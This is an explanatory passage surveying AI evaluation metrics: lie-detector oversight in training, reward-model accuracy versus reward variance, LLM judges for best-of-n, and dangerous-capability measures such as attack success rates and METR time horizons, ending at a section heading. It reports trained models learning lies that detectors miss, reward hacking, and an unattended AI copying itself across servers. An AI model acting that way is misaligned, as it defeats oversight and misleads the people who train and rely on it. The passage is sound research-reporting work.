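Nobody could have predicted these outcomes from the detector's AUROC, because moving the threshold changes the TPR but not the AUROC. The TPR was around 70% at an FPR of 0.1% and about 91% at an FPR of 1%. At the 0.1% FPR, the trained model was honest only if a strong penalty kept it close to the model it started from. With a weak penalty, about 90% of its replies were lies that the detector missed. At the 1% FPR, the penalty mattered much less. A developer who chose the 0.1% FPR to save money on reviewers could end up with a much less honest model.

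For this kind of training, X is a better choice than Y, although Y is the better monitor when lies are rare. At an FPR of 10%, X catches 90% of lies, and because half of the replies in this dataset are lies, nine in ten of its flags are correct. Y would have to flag 64% of honest replies to catch as many lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend a TPR above 90%, so X is close to good enough and Y is not.

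*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with larger models, up to 405 billion parameters. When the detector's training data matched the task, its AUROC was above 0.98 for every model, but the honesty of the trained models still depended on the TPR. At TPRs of 90% or more, training substantially reduced lying at every size. With a 99% TPR, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This drop is encouraging, but about one in seven of the largest model's replies was still an undetected lie, even though the detector would look nearly perfect if judged by its AUROC.

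The detectors were much less reliable on unfamiliar data. This showed up partly as missed lies for Cooney and colleagues, who fixed the FPR on ordinary chat, and as false alarms for Hollinsworth and colleagues, who chose thresholds to reach a given TPR. When their training and test data matched, the FPR at a TPR of 90% was below 3% for all models with more than 1 billion parameters. When they trained the detector on a different set of lies, the FPR rose above 30% for Qwen models. In another test, they trained the detector on replies written by other AI systems and applied it to replies from the model in training. At high TPRs, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

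If half of the replies are lies, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% sends 60% of all replies to the careful reviewers, and a quarter of those are honest. This much review might be tolerable. But Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that real preference data would not always pair a truth with a lie. If only 1% of replies were lies, the same detector would send about 31% of replies to the reviewers, and 97% of those would be honest.

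Cundy and Gleave also tested a cheaper version that penalizes every flagged reply without review. It produced about as little undetected lying as the original, even in a test where the false positive rate reached roughly 50%. As they point out, though, the dataset doesn't measure how good an honest reply is, so the experiment can't show what a model loses when training punishes half of its honest answers.

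## Does a more accurate reward model lead to better behaviour?

A lie detector can supply part of a model's reward in training, but most of the reward usually comes from a reward model, which scores answers as people would. Researchers test a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have already marked the better one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. It works like AUROC, except that it only compares answers to the same prompt.

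Developers use reward models in two main ways, and a reward model can be excellent for one and poor for the other. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the answers of a language model in training, called the policy, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

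Suppose a policy has four possible answers to a prompt. It writes the excellent one 20% of the time, the passable one 30%, the poor one 50%, and gibberish almost never. Two hypothetical reward models score the answers as follows.

| | Excellent | Passable | Poor | Gibberish | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 100% |
| Steep model | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.80 | 50% |

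The steep model ranks the excellent answer first and the other three in reverse order, so it gets three of the six pairs right. In best-of-2 sampling, the flat model always picks the better answer. The steep model picks the poor answer over the passable one whenever the policy writes one of each, which happens 30% of the time. But in reinforcement learning, the policy learns much faster from the steep model than from the flat one.

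### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

In the simplest mathematical model of training, each answer y has its own adjustable number, and raising that number makes the answer more likely. Training changes the number at a rate of

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes the answer, r(y) is the answer's reward, and V is the average reward of the policy's answers. With the flat model, V is 0.987, so the excellent answer gets a push of 0.2 × 0.013 = 0.0026. With the steep model, V is −0.55 and the push is 0.2 × 1.55 = 0.31, about 120 times as strong. The flat model spends nearly its whole range on separating gibberish from everything else, which is no help to a policy that never writes gibberish.

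*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general result about reward variance, the average squared gap between the reward of the policy's answers and V. In the example, the reward variance is 0.00006 for the flat model and 0.60 for the steep one. At any moment, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the sum of π(y)²(r(y) − V)² over all answers. This rate can't exceed the reward variance, which is the same sum with π(y) in place of π(y)², so when the variance starts low, the average reward rises slowly at first.

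The harder part of the proof shows that low variance also limits how fast the slope can change, so training that starts slowly can't quickly speed up. The time it takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies to both the reward model's own score and the true reward, meaning the quality that people care about.

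Accuracy doesn't appear in this limit. Under a second theorem, every starting policy has a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward as slowly as you like, and another that gets almost every pair wrong but raises it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof works like the steep model above. It scores one good answer far above all the others, and the order of the rest hardly matters. Such a model's accuracy can be as low as 50% with four answers and 0.2% with a thousand.

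Nobody is likely to train such a reward model by accident, and the theorem doesn't mean that accuracy is bad. Razin and colleagues show that reward models at almost every level of accuracy can be good or bad for training a policy. They also prove, in a third theorem, that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers but give nearly equal scores to another's. A benchmark that tests reward models on their own therefore can't rank them correctly for every policy.

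### Did less accurate reward models teach better in practice?

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset. They used scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgment. They then trained five reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the pairs came from Pythia's own answers. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores but moved them closer together without changing their order. The team put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance.

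| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect models even raised the true reward more than training directly on ArmoRM, which was the true reward.

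After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five ordinary models identically, so these five can't show which of the two matters more. Accuracy on the dataset's answers, which is closest to what a public benchmark measures, ranks them in almost the opposite order. I think the more useful lesson for someone choosing among ordinary reward models is to test them on answers from the policy they will train.

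The advantage of the less accurate models also didn't last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did with ArmoRM, and it could fall because of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to give answers that score well but aren't good. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. A reward model needs both accuracy and variance to train a policy well, and which of the four worked best depended on the policy.

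### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, shows that some mistakes by a reward model speed up learning. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer (reward 1) 0.1% of the time, a mediocre answer (reward 0.8) 10% of the time, and answers with a reward of −1 the rest of the time. The average reward is −0.818. The push on each answer is its probability times the gap between its reward and that average, which is 0.001 × 1.818 = 0.0018 for the excellent answer and 0.1 × 1.618 = 0.16 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer therefore grows about 90 times as fast and crowds out the excellent one.

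Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives that answer the lowest reward prevents this, even though the error lowers its pairwise accuracy.

They saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the reply with a verb. When the model got half marks for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the one that was already easier for it, but it could learn both when it got marks only for following both. In some other cases, half marks worked and all-or-nothing marks failed.

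The theory also suggests a better accuracy metric. If a bad answer's reward is below the policy's current average, training generally makes that answer less likely, even if the reward model wrongly ranks it above a better one. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy therefore ignores a ranking error when all the worse answers score below that average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory explains well why accuracy can mislead, but it has not yet produced a metric developers can rely on.

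### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores. It involves no training, so reward variance doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. But real judges are far from perfect, and researchers often test them with a metric that doesn't separate two kinds of agreement.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and each answer had a reference score for quality. GPT-5 acted as the judge and scored every answer from 0 to 100. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would accept as reasonable.

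Recovery measures how much the judge's choices are worth:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks).

Recovery has the same form as the performance gap recovered in studies of weak supervision. It is 0% for a judge that picks at random and 100% for one that always finds the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

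A judge's scores can correlate well with true quality and still be a poor guide to choosing between answers. Suppose four answers to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, and four answers to a hard prompt have 0.35, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25. A judge gives 90 to every answer to the easy prompt and 30 to every answer to the hard one. The correlation is 0.99, but recovery is zero because answers to the same prompt all get the same score.

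In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the remaining within-prompt correlation is only 0.27. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two parts:

overall = between-prompt correlation × √(0.74 × 0.81) + within-prompt correlation × √(0.26 × 0.19).

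The second term is 0.27 × 0.22 = 0.06, so only about an eighth of the 0.47 comes from agreement about which answer to a prompt is better. The choice among answers depends entirely on this agreement, yet the overall correlation would still be 0.41 without it and would rise only to 0.63 if it were perfect.

### Ties and direct comparisons

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, so its pairwise accuracy depends on how ties are counted. When it gave the answers different scores, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. If we treat each tie as a coin toss, as best-of-n sampling effectively does, its accuracy is 55.2%. A reader who saw only the 67.6% figure would think the judge much more useful than it is.

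Landesberg then showed GPT-5 two answers at once and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in best-of-2 sampling rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores did not show. In 3,662 of these pairs, it had given both answers the same score although the reference ranked one higher. When asked to compare the two answers in these pairs directly, it almost always picked one, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

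The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which inflated recovery for both methods. The results also don't guarantee that direct comparison is better when choosing among more than two answers. In a partial best-of-4 test, direct comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but the data had gaps. In a stricter best-of-4 test with a limited budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

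Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does. Within-prompt correlation gives the same order except that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini are swapped. So in this small sample, overall correlation was misleading about how useful a judge is, but not about which judge to choose.

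Comparing judges by overall correlation is less safe when they have different test sets or when someone has adjusted their scores. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at choosing among the good answers. Recalibrating the five judges' scores without changing their order raised overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery.

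Many developers draw all n answers from a single model, which makes the answers harder to tell apart. In a pilot that did this, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot covered only 24 prompts, so the exact numbers mean little, but it would be unwise to assume that recovery measured on a mixed set of models will hold for a single model.

### The evidence for accuracy

The case against accuracy so far depends largely on proofs and on reward models built to demonstrate the problem. Several studies have tested how well accuracy predicts results for more ordinary reward models.

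In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible gain a policy achieved when it used the copy instead of the standard. More accurate copies usually led to better results, both in best-of-n sampling and in training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. But copies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

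They also tested calibration, which was a poor guide to results in both best-of-n sampling and training. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, correlated at only 0.17 with results in best-of-n sampling and 0.06 with results in training, while accuracy on the same data correlated at 0.66 and 0.67.

The choice of test pairs mattered too. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n sampling when each pair had a middling answer and a poor one, and for PPO when each pair had one of the best answers and a middling one. PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on the reward model's ability to rank very good answers.

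*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most realistic test, because real people judged the trained models. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 chatbots. The team used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the copies' answers. The team then checked which metrics, calculated from the benchmark's human choices, had predicted those votes.

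| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agreement with people on individual pairs | 0.77 |
| Row-wise Pearson | Agreement on each chatbot's win rates against the others | Some, but below accuracy |
| Separability | How often the reward model can confidently tell two chatbots apart | Some, but below accuracy |
| Confidence agreement | Agreement with people where it is confident | Some, but below accuracy |
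| Brier score | Quality of its probabilities about which chatbot is better | Below accuracy |
| Spearman and Kendall | Agreement on the ranking of the 20 chatbots | Near zero |

The Brier score here is for whole chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how well a Brier score on individual answers would have done. The near-zero result for rankings fits Landesberg's argument, since a reward model can rank chatbots correctly by overall quality without correctly ranking the answers of a given chatbot.

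Frick and colleagues also used math, coding and other tasks with answers that a program can check. Each prompt had 32 answers, and the metrics were accuracy, AUROC and three measures of best-of-n performance. AUROC and accuracy predicted the votes best, and AUROC remained a good predictor across all five sets of tasks. Before calculating AUROC, the team rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes much of the difference between prompts. Without this step, AUROC could have had the same weakness as Landesberg's overall correlation.

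With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. There were also clear exceptions. InternLM2-20B was more accurate than the smaller InternLM2-7B on the checkable tasks (63% versus 60%), but the policy trained with it had an Arena score of 1173, compared with 1204 for the smaller model's policy and 1178 for Llama before training.

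A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the votes slightly better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 when the score was accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training, much as models trained against lie detectors learned which lies the detectors missed.

The training method also favored accuracy. Frick and colleagues used DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, and they needed the reward model only to pick the better answer in each pair. If its scores had been closer together but in the same order, the training data would have been the same. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected the problem that Razin and colleagues found, so the two results don't conflict.

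### When the reward model and the policy come from different families

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The team also used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 responses, on seven tasks that included math, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark scores and performance on these tasks was 0.87.

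They also used 17 of the reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and training it with DPO instead raised the average to 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores led to worse policies, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the same level as DPO, so a higher benchmark score within that range did not lead to a better policy.

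Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. Reward models are normally retrained language models, and these had started from a Llama model trained differently from the policy's. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The theorem about different policies may explain this, since a reward model from another family may not separate the answers this policy writes. But Malik and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish the cause.

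*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which answer suits a particular user. Accuracy on the benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results in best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with results after PPO. Ma and colleagues call these correlations strong, mainly because two earlier benchmarks did worse. With six reward models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

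### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before they choose an answer. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, for example, they scored 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs of answers. But when each was used to train the same policy, the policy improved steadily with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B, while its reward kept rising in both cases.

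RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed in how often they made the correct choice for the wrong reason. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each model's explanations with a reference on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. RRM-32B had the wrong reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly picks the kinder answer, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such choices may learn to add bullet points.

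The fidelity score is the share of pairs for which the reward model makes the right choice for the right reason. Across seven reward models and three benchmarks, it correlated with the policy's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

One reward model, RRM-32B, accounts for much of this gap. For the other six, the correlations calculated from Lai and colleagues' reported scores are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Two of those six were also trained to give the right reasons, with a reward almost identical to the fidelity score, so that training may have helped the policies in some way other than by raising fidelity. Still, a developer would very much want to avoid a reward model like RRM-32B, and could not have spotted the problem from its accuracy.

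### Which metric predicts which use?

The correlations between accuracy and results vary widely across these studies.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
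| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | 0.37 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 |

Part of the variation comes from which reward models each study tested. Malik and colleagues included many weak ones, and almost any sensible metric can separate weak models from strong ones. Frick and colleagues chose popular models with high scores on the original RewardBench, and among these, scores on that benchmark correlated negatively with the votes. A developer usually chooses among a few good reward models, so a correlation of 0.87 across a wide range of quality probably overstates how much a benchmark will help.

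For best-of-n sampling, accuracy within prompts is the right metric to start with, if ties count as half. Recovery is better because it gives more weight to choices where the answers differ a lot in quality. Both metrics need test answers from the same model that best-of-n will sample from. Accuracy within prompts also suits DPO, since only the order of the answers enters the training data.

For reinforcement learning, a developer should measure both accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own answers. This combination did best in an experiment by Razin and colleagues, which tested only a handful of reward models. Accuracy on a public benchmark is useful mainly for ruling out bad candidates. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own family, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

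## How does the metric decide whether a dangerous capability is present?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do something dangerous, on its own or for a malicious user, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a virus. Developers and governments want a yes-or-no answer because they use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. But a model may succeed on only some tasks or attempts, or complete only part of a task, and the metric determines whether that counts as having the capability.

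### At least once, or every time

Suppose model M always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, while model N solves every task 20% of the time.

| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 50% | 20% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 50% | 89% |
| Ten successes in ten attempts | 50% | 0.00001% |

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. The table averages these chances over all the tasks. When one success is enough, N overtakes M at four attempts, with an average of 59%.

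The middle row matters for a persistent misuser, such as someone who wants working code to exploit a software flaw. They can test each attempt and keep the one that works, so N is the more dangerous model even though it fails four times in five. This assumes that they can recognize a success and that failures do them little harm. An intruder whose first attempt alerts the defenders may get only one try, so the top row is more relevant in that case.

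The bottom row matters for an agent that works unattended, because nobody is there to discard its failures. An AI copying itself from server to server unnoticed would need to succeed every time. M could do this if it could solve the tasks involved, but N almost never could.

Being able to check the work matters even more when an attack has several steps. Suppose there are five steps and the model completes each one 20% of the time. A misuser who can check each step and repeat it needs five tries per step on average, or 25 in all. Someone who learns only at the end whether the attack worked needs all five steps to succeed in the same run, which happens on average once in 3,125 runs.

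Real models fall between M and N. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, runs each of its software tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, in none on another third, and in some on the rest. Its score is therefore about 33% if every run must succeed and about 67% if one success is enough.

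The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's longest tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee.

Six runs are also too few to show that a model can never solve a task. If it solves the task 20% of the time, all six runs will fail about a quarter of the time. If it solves the task 90% of the time, all six will succeed about half the time, which could make it look more reliable than it is.

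*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests AI systems on cyberattacks against realistic simulated networks. As of June 2026, frontier systems could complete a meaningful share of the tasks, including some that required them to gain a foothold in a network and then spread inside it, but they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. That unreliability is more reassuring about an unattended agent than about a criminal with many targets. If an attack has an independent 1% chance of working on each network, someone who tries 300 networks has a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

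The result also depends on the budget for each attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence from the UK AI Security Institute that models do better on cyber tasks when evaluators give them a larger budget. A capability can therefore seem absent because the evaluator stopped too early, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the budget for each.

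### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If abilities improve gradually, evaluators have some warning before a dangerous one appears. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that abilities do not always improve gradually. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

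In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the sudden jumps might be an artifact of the metric. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 20 tokens long, and the model has the same chance of getting each token right. Exact match gives credit only if all 20 are right, so the exact-match rate is the per-token accuracy raised to the power of 20.

| Per-token accuracy | Per-token log loss | Exact-match rate |
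|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

From the first row to the last, per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter, while the exact-match rate rises about seventyfold. Either column can be calculated from the other, but on a chart only the exact-match rate seems to rise suddenly from zero. A small test exaggerates this effect. With 100 questions, a model in the first row has about a 31% chance of getting none right, and an evaluator might then conclude that it has no ability.

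Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in published results. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), as models grew, accuracy and exact match jumped sharply, while log loss and token-level probabilities improved smoothly and predictably.

One reply is that a smooth metric may measure something other than the ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to scoring multiple-choice answers by the probability a model gives the correct option. Suppose a small model gives the text of each of four options a probability of 1%, and a larger model gives each 5%. The correct answer is now five times as likely, but the larger model is no better at choosing it over the wrong ones.

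The paper makes a similar objection to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had also used. It considers two models that ignore the question, on a test where each of four options is correct equally often. Using a version of the score that adds up the errors on all four options, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model is better calibrated, but neither has any discrimination, so the Brier score could improve smoothly just because models are becoming less overconfident.

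The paper instead looks at pre-training loss, the log loss of a model's predictions of ordinary text. It calls an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. On some tasks, performance rose sharply only once the loss had fallen below a certain threshold, and this threshold remained under continuous metrics.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear. It still finds discontinuities in tasks including modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and French-to-English translation. The survey also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, show no emergence. Performance counted as emergent only if the difference between the best and worst results was 100 times the median difference between models,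 which is a very demanding test. If each new model halves the per-token error, the exact-match rate in the 20-token example might go from almost zero to 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. The total rise is only about four times the median step.

Some jumps come from the metric and others probably don't. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is also about what a metric shows about mastery of the task, which matters especially for dangerous capabilities. An exploit with 95% of its tokens right usually won't run, so exact match, or a test of whether the code works, is the better guide to what a misuser can do today. The per-token metric is more useful as a warning, if it measures progress towards telling right answers from wrong ones.

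The same paper cites Lu and colleagues (2024), who attribute many apparent jumps to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. If they are right, an evaluator who leaves out the examples could miss an ability that someone misusing the model would find by including them.

### Two time horizons from one curve

METR's best-known metric is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given probability. Skilled people attempt the same tasks as the AI, and the geometric mean of their successful times is usually the task's length. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

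ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t. A higher α means more success on tasks of every length, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer.

The 50% horizon is the length at which p = 0.5. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β. For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4 = 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(1.39/β) times as long as the 80% horizon, and this ratio is larger when the curve is flatter.

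The ranking of two models can reverse between the two levels, as it did in METR's first estimates for two models from late 2025. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*). The last three rows below follow from the two published horizons.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
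|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 42 min |
| 80% horizon | 27 min | 32 min |
| β | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10% horizon | about 206 h | about 35 h |
| 99% horizon | about 7 seconds | about 45 seconds |

Opus has the longer horizon at a 50% success rate, but Codex-Max has the longer one at 80%. The curves cross at tasks of about 46 minutes, where both models succeed about 74% of the time. A misuser who needs only one success in ten attempts would prefer Opus by a wide margin, while someone who needs an unattended agent to be right 99% of the time would prefer Codex-Max.

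The 10% and 99% figures are too speculative to take literally because they extend the curves far beyond what the tasks can support. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Even the change in the two models' ranking between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the 50% horizons overlap, running from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus and from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for Codex-Max. A comment on the Opus result suggests that failures on very short tasks may have caused its low 80% horizon. Opus failed some tasks shorter than a minute, while Codex-Max solved them all. A few failures like these flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% one. Opus also succeeded on about half of the tasks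 between 4 and 16 hours long but only a quarter of those between 2 and 4 hours, a pattern that no steadily falling curve can fit.

The choice of curve could make the swap disappear. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In one version, which METR had also tried, every system has the same slope, β, so the one with the higher α has the longer horizon at every success level. This version predicted held-out results better than METR's original curves on 11 of 12 metrics based on proper scoring rules. That is a good reason to doubt small differences in slope, though better predictions on average don't prove that Opus and Codex-Max have the same slope.

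Nguyen and Fithian also found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time it takes a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of Opus and Codex-Max are at the edge of this range, so the five-minute difference between them could reflect a tiny difference in ability.

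More recently, METR has had too few difficult tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added tasks to the original set, and the estimated doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported that public models' abilities that could speed up AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

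The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human task times behind METR's estimates, which leave out people who tried a task and failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A safety policy that takes effect at a fixed number of hours would therefore depend heavily on how METR times people.

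Horizons can also be much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates from public benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on benchmarks in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes.

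Part of such a gap may come from the high success level. Naam's critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks. Suppose 20% of real assignments are impossible, perhaps because their instructions contradict each other. Even a perfect agent would then succeed on only 80% of assignments, and an agent that made any mistakes would have no 80% horizon, though its 50% horizon could still be many hours. But METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, so impossible tasks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

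### A trial with 153 novices

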